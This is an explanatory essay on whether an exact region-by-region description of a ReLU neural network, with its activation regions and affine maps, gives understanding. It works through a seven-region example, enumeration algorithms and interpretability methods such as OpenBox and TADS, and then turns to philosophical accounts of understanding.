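# Why a complete region-by-region description of a neural network need not yield understanding

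## What is a region-by-region description of a neural network?

A region-by-region description of a neural network is a list that divides the network's possible inputs into regions and gives one simple formula for the network's output in each region. Such a list exists for every network whose units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type. The list is exact, so anyone who had it could work out the network's output for any input without using the network itself.

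Engineers often call neural networks black boxes because a training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside them. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of regions as a way to interpret them. It is less clear whether a person who has the whole list understands the network, and that depends partly on what the list contains.

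### How a ReLU network computes

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called its bias. A ReLU unit outputs this total, z, if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written max(0, z). These outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The final layer normally takes weighted sums without applying the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and a region-by-region description covers the network after training, when they are fixed.

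A ReLU unit behaves like a switch. It passes its total, z, along unchanged when it is on and outputs 0 when it is off. Everything else in the network is multiplication by constants and addition. The activation pattern for a given input is which units are on and which are off, usually written as a string of ones and zeros. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) use these definitions in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* and count a unit as off when its total is exactly 0.

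### From a pattern to a formula

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of ReLU units between its input and output. Let x be the input, W₁ the matrix (table) of weights in the first hidden layer and b₁ that layer's biases. The totals in that layer are W₁x + b₁. The ReLU replaces the negative totals with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

If the activation pattern is known, ordinary multiplication does the same job. Let D₁ be a matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, where it has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The first layer's outputs are then D₁(W₁x + b₁). The second layer does the same to what it receives, with its own weights, biases and diagonal matrix, and the output layer takes one last weighted sum. Substituting each step into the next gives

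y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

For a fixed pattern, the matrices in front of x are all constant, so they multiply out to a single matrix A. The terms in the bracket add up to a single vector b. The network therefore computes y = Ax + b, an affine map in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Adding layers makes the product longer, but the map is still affine.

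The pattern also determines where the formula holds. Once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, each unit's total is an affine function of the input. A unit is on when this total is greater than 0 and off when it is at most 0. The pattern therefore gives one linear inequality per unit, which restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary (a line when the input has two dimensions, a plane when it has three, a hyperplane in general).

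The inequalities for later layers assume the states of earlier ones, but this is not circular. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows why by working up from the first layer. That layer's inequalities involve only the input, so any input that satisfies them puts the layer in the assumed states. The second layer's formulas are then correct for that input, and the same reasoning applies to each layer after it.

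Activation regions are also convex, so the straight segment between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. Along such a segment each affine total changes at a constant rate, so a total that is positive at both ends is positive all along it, and the same holds for a total that is 0 or below at both ends. Each entry in the region list needs four items. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write these as a matrix and a vector for the inequalities and a matrix and a vector for the affine map.

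### A network with seven regions

Stargalla and colleagues give an example small enough to write out in full. The network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. All biases are 0. Units 1, 2 and 3 receive x, y and −y. If uᵢ is the output of unit i, then unit 4 receives −u₁ + u₂ − u₃, unit 5 receives u₂ and unit 6 receives u₃. The network's output is u₄ − u₅ + u₆, which equals max(−y, min(0, −x)).

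In the pattern 110110, units 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on. Units 1 and 2 are both on only if x > 0 and y > 0, which forces unit 3 off, so the first layer outputs x, y and 0. Unit 4 receives y − x, so it is on only if y > x. Unit 5 receives y, which is already positive, and unit 6 receives 0 and stays off. The region is therefore all inputs with x > 0 and y > x, and the output there is (y − x) − y, or −x. The same steps give the other rows.

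| Activation pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | −y (which is 0 here) |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |

This is the complete region list. The input (2, 1) meets the conditions in the sixth row, which gives an output of −1. Running the network gives the same answer. The first layer outputs 2, 1 and 0, the second outputs 0, 1 and 0, and the final sum is −1.

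Six units, each either on or off, allow 64 strings of ones and zeros, but only seven appear in the table. For instance, units 2 and 3 can never both be on, because they receive y and −y. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) point out in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* that, in general, a string may correspond to an empty region, so anyone compiling a list has to find out which patterns occur.

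### What counts as a region

The table has seven rows but only three distinct formulas: 0, −x and −y. The "number of linear regions" in this network can be seven, three or a number in between, depending on which definition a paper uses. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent, and applied all six to this network.

Counting activation patterns gives seven regions. Two of these are rays with no area, so authors who require a region to have the full dimension of the input space count five. Both counts depend on the network's internal construction, while the other four definitions depend only on the function. If the regions must be convex and fit together edge to edge, the smallest possible number is four, because the inputs with output −y span more than half a turn around the origin and must be divided to form convex regions, though the cut can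 be made in many places. If the regions need only be connected, there are three, whether or not they include their boundaries. There are also three if separate patches with the same formula count as one region. These last three counts can differ for other functions. For another function of two variables, Stargalla and colleagues obtain nine connected regions without boundaries, eight with boundaries, and seven when separate patches with the same formula count as one.

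The treatment of boundaries has caused errors. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a published algorithm that counts adjacent regions with the same affine function as one. Stargalla and colleagues point out that these are not the regions the algorithm's author had defined, because a region that includes its boundary can continue along a line into a neighbouring region. The small network has such a line where y = 0 and x > 0. The output there is 0, which agrees with both the formula 0 and the formula −y, so the ray belongs to two regions when boundaries are included.

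From here on, "activation region" means the set of all inputs that share one pattern, including sets that are rays. A "linear piece" is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map, ignoring boundaries. The small network has seven activation regions and three linear pieces, and the piece with output −y combines four activation regions. A region list has one row for each activation region. Omitting the two rays would lose no information about the output, because the function is continuous and the formulas on either side of each ray agree along it.

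### What the list settles and what it leaves out

The list completely describes the network's outputs. Every input falls in exactly one activation region, and the affine map for that region gives the network's exact output, even for inputs that nobody has tried. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, stress that the description involves no approximation or simplification. As Vincent and Schwager point out, the list makes explicit all the regions and affine maps that the weights already contain implicitly.

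It is not complete with respect to the network itself, because different networks can compute the same function. Some of the differences are trivial. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing. Nor does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Other differences go deeper, as an example from Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, shows. Writing ρ(z) for max(0, z), they compare

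ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1).

The left-hand network has two hidden layers with one unit each, and the right-hand network has a single hidden layer with two units. Both output 0 for negative x, x itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger x. Their three linear pieces are identical, but as x increases past 1, a unit switches off in one network and a unit switches on in the other. Someone who knew only the pieces could not tell which network had produced them, or even how many layers it had.

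A network's function sometimes determines its weights, and so its mechanism, but this is not guaranteed in general and depends on the weights. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), found that it is often possible, in practice as well as in theory, to recover a network from its function up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar, in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two has a range of weight settings that the function determines in this way. They also constructed networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed.

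Even where the weights are recoverable in principle, a list of linear pieces does not show them. The seven-region network has eighteen weights, seven of them 0. In the region where y > x > 0, they all multiply out to the pair (−1, 0), the coefficients of x and y in the output −x, and each unit's contribution is no longer visible. The list also omits some changes inside the network. When y is negative and x rises past 0, unit 1 switches on, but unit 4 stays off, so the output formula does not change. A list of activation regions has a boundary there that a list of linear pieces lacks. Keeping the activation patterns as labels records that unit 1 switched, but not what it was computing or where it sent the result.

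### How researchers produce a list

One method splits the input space layer by layer. Each first-layer unit has a flat boundary where its total is 0, and together these boundaries cut the input space into cells. Within a cell the first layer is affine, so the second-layer units also have flat boundaries, which cut the cell further. These cuts differ from cell to cell but meet where the cells meet, so a later unit's boundary looks like a line or plane that bends. In the seven-region network, the first layer cuts the plane into four quadrants along x = 0 and y = 0. Unit 4 then cuts only the quadrant where x and y are both positive, along y = x, which gives the five regions with area.

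Balestriero and LeCun split the regions by recursive search. For each unit, a linear program (a standard computation for systems of linear inequalities) tests whether the unit's boundary crosses the current region. If it does, the search continues on both sides of the boundary; if not, it moves on to the next unit. The search therefore skips the many patterns that correspond to no region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that a layer-by-layer procedure of this kind finds every activation region of full dimension. Drammis and colleagues divide the work among many processors.

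Vincent and Schwager's algorithm instead moves from each region to its neighbours. It starts from one input, reads off the activation pattern and writes down the inequalities that define the region. Many of these are redundant because other inequalities imply them, so the algorithm uses linear programs to identify the ones that form faces of the region. It then steps across each face, works out the pattern on the other side and repeats the process until no unvisited neighbours remain. If it has to stop early, it still leaves a correct partial list, whereas a layer-by-layer method delivers its results only at the end.

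Gaines and Bi (2026) show in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, exactly one unit changes state when an input crosses a face. The seven-region network is an exception. Moving from the region where 0 < y ≤ x to the region where y is negative changes the pattern from 110010 to 101001. Four units flip together because they all have their boundary at y = 0. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that determines which units must flip in such cases.

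Running the network on many random inputs and noting the patterns cannot replace exact enumeration, because it misses small regions. Balestriero and LeCun compared the two approaches on a single layer of 64 units with eight inputs and random weights. Exact enumeration found 8,396 regions, while random sampling found about 2,875 in the same amount of time. Exact methods are limited by the number of regions, and Gaines and Bi describe the full computation as intractable for most networks.

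### Which networks have such a list

The derivation works for any network whose operations are each affine or made of finitely many affine parts. ReLU is the standard case, but Balestriero and LeCun note that the absolute value, "leaky" ReLUs (which multiply negative totals by a small constant where a ReLU would output 0) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers) also qualify. So do convolutional layers, common in image recognition, because they are weighted sums with a particular arrangement of weights. Some classifiers, including those that Chu and colleagues study, end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. In these networks, the affine maps give the scores before the softmax is applied.

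Current language models fall outside this class. They are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary units with a mechanism called attention, and neither part is normally piecewise linear. The original transformer used ReLUs, but according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 replaced them with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape, and modern models widely use SwiGLU. SwiGLU passes one weighted sum of the input through another smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. With suitable parameters it computes the square of its input, which no finite list of affine formulas can reproduce. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Gemma as models that use gated units of this family.

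A smooth unit can closely approximate a ReLU. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the difference between a ReLU and SiLU, another popular smooth unit, as |t|/(1 + e^|t|) for a total t. The difference is never more than about 0.28 and is negligible when t is far from zero. A list made by substituting ReLUs might therefore approximate some networks fairly well, but it would not be exact, and small errors in one layer feed into the next.

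Attention presents a separate obstacle. It combines information from different positions in a text, using a softmax to decide how much weight each position receives, and these weights vary smoothly with the input. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, observe that the standard methods for linear regions therefore do not apply directly. They study the "zero-temperature" limit, in which all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position and the choice of position divides the space into flat-sided cells. They also prove that ordinary softmax attention gives the highest weight to the same position, and that the limiting case approximates it very closely away from the boundaries between cells. Their counts are of regions in this simplified model, and the transformers people actually run have no exact list of this kind. The question of whether a complete region list amounts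 to understanding therefore concerns the most favourable case, in which the list exists.

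## Why do some researchers say the list makes a network transparent?

Some researchers say a region list makes a neural network transparent mainly because the list is exact, while most methods for explaining a network's output only approximate what the network does. Chu and colleagues object that the usual methods cannot guarantee that an explanation matches the network's behaviour. For example, a bank might explain why its network rejected a loan application by describing a simpler model whose outputs match the network's only most of the time.

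### Exact formulas instead of approximations

LIME is a popular approximate method. To explain one output, it makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results. The model's weights serve as the explanation. Other methods train a small decision tree to imitate the whole network. Researchers call these simpler models surrogates, and they can misrepresent the network.

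Chu and colleagues want an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar interpretations. Their method, OpenBox, computes the activation pattern of each training example. If the pattern is new, OpenBox adds the corresponding region and its affine map to the list. In a classifier, the coefficients of the affine map show how much each part of the input counts towards each class. The coefficients in the region's inequalities show why the input belongs to that region rather than a neighbouring one.

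The resulting list is usually partial because OpenBox leaves out any region that no training example reaches. For a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, 20,000 training points reached 266 regions. OpenBox can add a missing region whenever a new input lands there, so the explanation of any particular output is still exact.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks that sort pictures of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. Each picture has 784 pixels, and each class has one coefficient per pixel, so the coefficients for a class also form a picture. For the first network, the coefficients highlighted the heel and ankle of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag.

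They then compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images for each network. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for boots and bags and badly off for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it gave were below 0 or above 1. OpenBox was also better at finding the pixels that mattered, since blanking out the pixels it weighted most heavily changed the predictions more than blanking out those LIME weighted most heavily. The coefficients also helped explain mistakes. One network mistook a coat for a pullover because a scattered pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover's features than the coat's.

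The network's own formula is better evidence than a fitted formula for explaining a single output, even though it does not show the mechanism inside the network that produced the output.

Explanations are guaranteed to be consistent only for inputs in the same region, because the coefficients can change across a boundary. OpenBox gave an image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations about half the time, when both lay in the same region. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how many inputs share a region. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) examined a credit-scoring network with four hidden layers of 40 units. Its roughly 7,900 training records fell into 7,423 different regions, so very few pairs of borrowers are guaranteed the same explanation.

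### Lists rewritten as trees

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, put the same information into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Each question is whether a particular hidden unit is on. A complete path includes an answer for every unit, so it ends in the affine map for one activation pattern. Each path is a rule of the form "if these inequalities hold, use this formula". The method deletes paths that no input can follow.

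Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to 20 problems, from spotting forged banknotes to steering a simulated sheepdog, using networks with two hidden layers of five units. Their rules matched the networks' outputs on every test input. Ordinary decision trees trained to imitate the same networks matched them on about 85% to nearly 100% of inputs, depending on the problem, and LIME matched them on 69% to 99%.

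The exact rules were harder to read, however. They had 9 to 11 conditions each, while the imitation trees averaged between one and seven. Each condition in an exact rule also compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, rather than a single input as in an imitation tree. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that more conditions make a rule less transparent. The number of rules was less of a problem. The exact trees averaged between about 10 and 282 rules, and for the two sheepdog tasks they were smaller than the imitation trees, with 232 and 282 rules against 791 and 1,098.

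Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, make the strongest claim for this approach. They run the network on a symbol instead of numbers and split the calculation into two cases at every ReLU. They then merge duplicate branches and remove impossible ones. They call the result a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS) and describe it as a "white-box" model, the opposite of a black box.

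### The argument from equivalence

The reasoning behind these claims has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The list, or the tree made from it, gives the same output as the network for every input.
2. People can understand decision trees, rules and linear models.
3. Therefore, the list or tree explains the network.

Schlüter and colleagues make almost exactly this argument. They prove that the tree is equivalent to the network. For the premise about people, they quote a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which reports that the field recognises a small set of interpretable models, including trees, rules and linear models, and considers them easy for humans to understand. They then conclude, as a corollary, that TADS provide "precise solutions to the model explanation problem".

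The equivalence is not in doubt, but the premise that people can understand decision trees is weaker, because the quoted passage describes what researchers consider understandable and does not mention size. A tree with five questions and a tree with five million are both decision trees, and it would take experiments, not a corollary, to show whether people can follow both.

Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that nobody needs to read a whole tree at once. To explain one output, a reader follows only one path. In a well-balanced tree, doubling the number of leaves adds only one question to each path. Schlüter and colleagues similarly say that following any single output's path through the tree directly explains that output.

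This reply works if the paths are short and the questions are simple, but in these trees a path can contain one question for every hidden unit, and each question can involve every input. The network that distinguishes boots from bags has 784 inputs, hidden layers of eight and two units, and two outputs, for a total of 6,304 weights and biases. A full entry for one of its regions consists of ten inequalities and two output formulas, each with 784 coefficients and a constant. That entry contains 9,420 numbers, more than the whole network. Chu and colleagues shorten the entries by deleting redundant inequalities, but a single remaining inequality still involves hundreds of pixels.

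Schlüter and colleagues regard neural networks as black boxes partly because calculating the output for even a single input is far beyond the human mind. By that standard, a tree whose questions each involve 784 pixels is also a black box.

The reply is even less help with questions about the network as a whole. A lender might want to know whether a better credit score ever increases the predicted risk of default. The lender cannot tell from one path, because the answer depends on every leaf. A computer can check them all, which makes the list useful for verification, but the lender would be relying on the computer's search rather than understanding the tree.

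The argument also has a logical problem, because equivalence runs in both directions. If a model were interpretable whenever it was equivalent to an interpretable one, the original network would already be interpretable and nobody would need to convert it. Defenders of the argument must therefore hold that the form of a description matters as well as the function it describes. That is reasonable, but a description's form includes its size, so its size matters too.

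Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that a TADS may be exponentially larger than its network. They describe the conversion as a "trade of size for transparency" that turns explanation into a problem of scale. This assumes that the TADS remains transparent as it grows, which is the point in dispute.

### The XOR example

Schlüter and colleagues illustrate their method with XOR, a problem small enough to work through by hand. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In their version, the inputs x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1, but only the four corners have a required answer. The output should be close to 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and close to 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Infinitely many functions meet these conditions. They suggest that a person would choose the simplest, |x − y|.

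A network with two hidden units can compute this function exactly:

|x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

If x is greater than y, only the first unit is on and the output is x − y. If y is greater than x, only the second is on and the output is y − x. The tree therefore needs one question, whether x is at least y, and two leaves. A reader can see that the output is the distance between the two inputs. In this case the argument from equivalence succeeds, because the tree is exact and a person can understand all of it.

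Schlüter and colleagues then trained two networks on the same problem, with the same architecture but different training settings. Both networks came close to the required values at the corners. The architecture had many more than two units because training failed on substantially smaller networks. The resulting trees were also much larger than the two-leaf tree, although the task had not changed.

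The extra branches correctly describe what the trained networks do, so an exact description has to include them. But they are not needed to solve XOR, and a reader looking for something like |x − y| would have to disregard them. Schlüter and colleagues say that trained networks generally contain a lot of noise from the training process, and they suggest that removing it could make the trees much smaller. An exact conversion cannot do this by itself because it does not distinguish noise from the part of the function that matters.

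The trees were more informative when the researchers compared the two networks. They subtracted one tree from the other to get a third, which gives the exact difference between the networks at every point. This tree was roughly double the size of the originals. Its size could have grown quadratically if every region of one network had overlapped every region of the other, so they took the moderate increase as a sign that the networks were similar.

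They then kept only the differences greater than 0.3, which gave a much smaller tree. It had eight regions where the networks differed by that much, all near the centre of the square and far from the corners where the problem fixes the answer. They also turned both networks into classifiers by counting any output of at least 0.5 as a 1. The classifiers agreed in the centre, where the outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the two classes.

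These results are exact, which sampling could not achieve. Outside those eight regions, the two networks never differ by more than 0.3, even at untested points. But the researchers discarded most of the detail in the difference tree to get a result they could state in a sentence. They also relied on plots to see where the networks differed, and they note that plotting the function is not feasible with more than two inputs.

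### Handwritten digits

The same research group took on a larger problem, recognising handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023). They state at the outset that fully explaining even a medium-sized network is well out of scope, so they ask only whether a small change to one particular image can alter the network's answer. For this they need only the part of the tree that covers inputs close to that image.

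Even that part is usually too large when there are 784 inputs. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and approximates each image by its position along the first few. They trained new networks on only these positions, with the following results.

| Inputs to the network | Accuracy on test images | Size of the tree around one image |
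|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 nodes |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 nodes |
| 784 (unrestricted) | 91% | intractable for all but quite small networks |

The 51-node tree covering the surroundings of a handwritten 9 is small enough for a patient reader to trace. The researchers used it to find an altered image that looks almost identical to the original but that the network classifies as a 5. This is a useful discovery about the network's reliability, but the network gets more than half of all digits wrong, and the tree describes its behaviour around only one image.

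With six inputs, the network still misreads about a quarter of the digits, and the tree is about 90 times larger. The comparison is rough because this tree covers the surroundings of a different image, a handwritten 1. Nolte and colleagues call 4,600 nodes "manageable computationally". A computer can handle a tree of that size, but it does not follow that a person can understand it. They also found that a network can stay about 90% accurate with a tenth of the inputs, but that still leaves dozens, and adding just four caused the growth in the table.

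Changing the network also changes what the tree explains. Nolte and colleagues defend the change by arguing that a network's only merit is the accuracy of its predictions, so replacing it with one that is easier to analyse and nearly as accurate does no harm. This is sensible for someone building a new system, but it does not help someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

### Making the list readable

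Researchers who favour region lists have also tried to make the lists simpler. Chu and colleagues concede that their ordinary network for coats and pullovers had "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand". They trained a second version with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and pushed many towards 0. The new coefficients clearly highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover. Accuracy on test images barely changed, at 86.7% compared with 86.8%. With the same constraints, the training images fell into 18 regions instead of 23, and in the network for boots and bags they fell into 3 instead of 78.

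This is probably the best evidence for the view that a list can make a network transparent. The descriptions are exact and short, and the constraints barely reduced accuracy. But these were easy cases, because one region, and so one linear formula, covered nearly all the training images, and people already considered linear formulas interpretable. In the constrained network for boots and bags, a single region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, and in the one for coats and pullovers, a single region contained more than 98%.

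Sudjianto and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, had a practical reason to want readable formulas. A regulated lender has to show that its models behave as business experience suggests they should, for instance that they link a lower credit score to a higher risk of default. In a linear model, anyone can check this by looking at the sign of a coefficient. The credit-scoring network with 7,423 regions has a linear model for each region, but 98.2% of them contain only one training record or only records with the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues regard the formulas for these regions as unreliable and usually redundant.

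They solve this by merging nearby regions with similar formulas, absorbing the smallest groups into larger neighbours, and fitting a new linear model to each group. In the credit-scoring example, all the regions merged into one. The researchers concluded that the network was more complicated than the data required and that logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, was enough.

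They also tried this on home loans, using a network with two hidden layers of five units. Merging reduced 62 regions to three groups. The largest group contained 85% of the loans, with mixed outcomes, and the important factors there were the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In the second group, where 90% of borrowers had defaulted, the most important factor was whether the borrower was up to date with payments. In the third, where about 15% had defaulted, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the 2007 financial crisis. A loan officer could understand and question this description. The merged model also ranked new loans by risk slightly better than the network did, scoring 0.839 compared with 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

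Merging does not always improve predictions. On an artificial problem with two classes arranged in concentric circles, it lowered the average score from 0.917 to 0.872. More importantly for the argument from equivalence, the merged models no longer match the network exactly. Sudjianto and colleagues fit the new formulas to the outcomes in the training data, such as whether borrowers defaulted, and not to the network's outputs. The three-group model of home loans may well be a better tool for the bank than the original network, but it replaces that network rather than describing it exactly.

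## What does understanding require beyond having all the facts?

Most philosophers think that understanding something takes more than having true beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain. Understanding involves grasping how things are connected, and many philosophers add that it gives people new abilities. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

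A region list is a set of true statements about a network. Suppose a bank analyst has a complete, searchable list for a credit-scoring network. When the analyst types in a borrower's details, a computer returns the region that contains them, along with its inequalities and formula. Philosophers' accounts of understanding differ on whether this analyst understands the network.

### Answering what-if questions

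Woodward's account of explanation is the most favourable to a region-by-region list. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), Woodward argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant, so doubling the charge doubles the field and doubling the distance halves it. The same reasoning shows what would happen if someone bent the wire into a circle, and that the field would be the same whether the wire was copper or iron. Woodward holds that giving this kind of information is both necessary and sufficient for explanation.

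The questions have to be about interventions, which change one thing and affect the outcome only through that thing. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the reading does not explain it. The generalisation used in an explanation must also hold under at least some interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance.

An analyst can intervene cleanly on a network's input, for example by raising a borrower's credit score and leaving everything else alone. The list of regions gives the exact output after any such change. By Woodward's standard, it therefore explains how the network's outputs depend on its inputs.

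A single row explains much less than the whole list, because its formula holds only inside its own region. Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation by the range of changes to the system being explained under which its generalisation still holds, not by the number of other systems it fits. A formula whose region contains one borrower is shallow by this measure. The whole list is not limited in this way, because another row applies whenever an input leaves a region.

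The list is less useful for questions about the network's parts. The small network with seven regions from the first section outputs max(−y, min(0, −x)). Removing unit 4 would change the output to −u₅ + u₆, which equals −y for every input, but no row contains this answer. A reader might work it out by comparing the rows on either side of the boundary where unit 4 switches on, but that means reconstructing part of the network, which is not always possible from its function.

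Woodward's account also gives no reason to prefer a shorter description. The seven rows and the formula max(−y, min(0, −x)) answer the same questions about inputs. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more generally, in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, that early versions of the account allow high-level explanations but do not show why these would ever be better than fine-grained ones. Anyone who thinks the formula provides more understanding than the rows needs a different account to justify that view.

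### Being able to use an explanation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alison Hills thinks understanding requires "cognitive control" over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. Someone might accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right, they would have to be able to follow the explanation, construct it themselves and modify it.

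The analyst can correctly report that a borrower was refused because certain inequalities held and a certain formula gave a high risk. But the analyst relies on the computer for this report. Without the computer, the analyst could not say whether the lender would refuse a borrower with a slightly higher income.

A reader of the seven-row table is in a better position, because they can work out behavior that no single row states. Suppose x is 1 and y rises from −2. The output falls from 2 to −1 as y reaches 1, then stays at −1 because the formula changes from −y to −x. The reader can work out what happens for other values of x in the same way. A person can therefore have the kind of control Hills describes over a short list, even an exact one.

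In *Understanding: not know-how*, Sullivan argues that these abilities are the same kind of cognitive abilities people use in ordinary knowledge. This does not help the analyst much, because Sullivan still counts drawing conclusions and answering questions among the abilities that make up understanding.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, proposes that such abilities come from a small core of information, from which a person who understands something can generate the rest. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for a logic exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and a few rules, and can rebuild the proof from them.

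In Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld measures length by minimum description length, which adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For example, a long sequence of alternating 0s and 1s needs only a short rule and a starting digit. Surprise accounting, which scores explanations of neural networks in bits, uses a similar idea.

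By this standard, someone who knows the formula max(−y, min(0, −x)) understands the small network's outputs better than someone who has memorised all seven rows. The formula is shorter, and every output in the table follows from it.

However, a complete description does not provide understanding just because it is short. In the boots-and-bags network from the previous section, the full entry for a single region is longer than all the weights and biases together. The weights are therefore a far more compressed description than the list of regions, and a computer can generate the whole list from them. But few people would say that someone who has the weights understands the network.

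Wilkenfeld argues that understanding also requires being able to use a compressed description of the facts. A computer might shorten a proof by storing a rule for repeated strings of symbols, but this would not help a human reconstruct the proof. Someone who only knows which button to press to get predictions does not understand much either, and an analyst with a complete region-by-region description of a network is in roughly the same position.

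Wilkenfeld says that scientists can understand something they need a computer to calculate if they know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to use the computer properly, or remember the results of earlier calculations. Similarly, after many searches, the analyst might learn that the predicted risk almost always rises as the credit score falls, except for borrowers with very small loans. The analyst's understanding would then come from this pattern, for which the list would be the evidence.

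Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who study the internal workings of neural networks, cite Wilkenfeld in *Evaluating Explanations* and hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. They also distinguish several measures of simplicity, and the region list scores differently on them. It does badly if simplicity means having few separate items or a short written description. But even an enormous list can count as fairly simple if a short program can produce it, and such a program needs only the network's weights and a method for finding the regions. This measure is a poor guide to what a person can understand, since it doesn't account for how long the program runs or how much it prints.

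Whether compression improves understanding also depends on what a person is trying to understand. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points scattered around a simple curve. A complicated polynomial can follow the points more closely than the curve does, but it also fits their random errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial gives a better understanding of those 22 points alone, while the simple curve gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world. Similarly, whether the extra regions of the trained XOR networks count as noise depends on whether someone wants to understand XOR or those particular networks.

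### Working through the model by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests a more practical test, called simulatability, under which people fully understand a model only if they can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation "in reasonable time". Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human abilities are so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

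The boots-and-bags network shows how a region list can fail this test. Its list is harder to simulate by hand than the network itself. Running the network on one image takes 6,292 multiplications, or about 17 hours at ten seconds each. Checking that the image belongs to a particular region and then applying the two output formulas takes 9,408 multiplications, or about 26 hours, unless someone has first removed the redundant inequalities. The person would also have to find the right region.

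Lipton notes that a decision tree can be enormous even when each path through it is short, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by its form alone. A long list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later researchers have built this into their methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, treats decision trees as simulatable only when their depth is limited.

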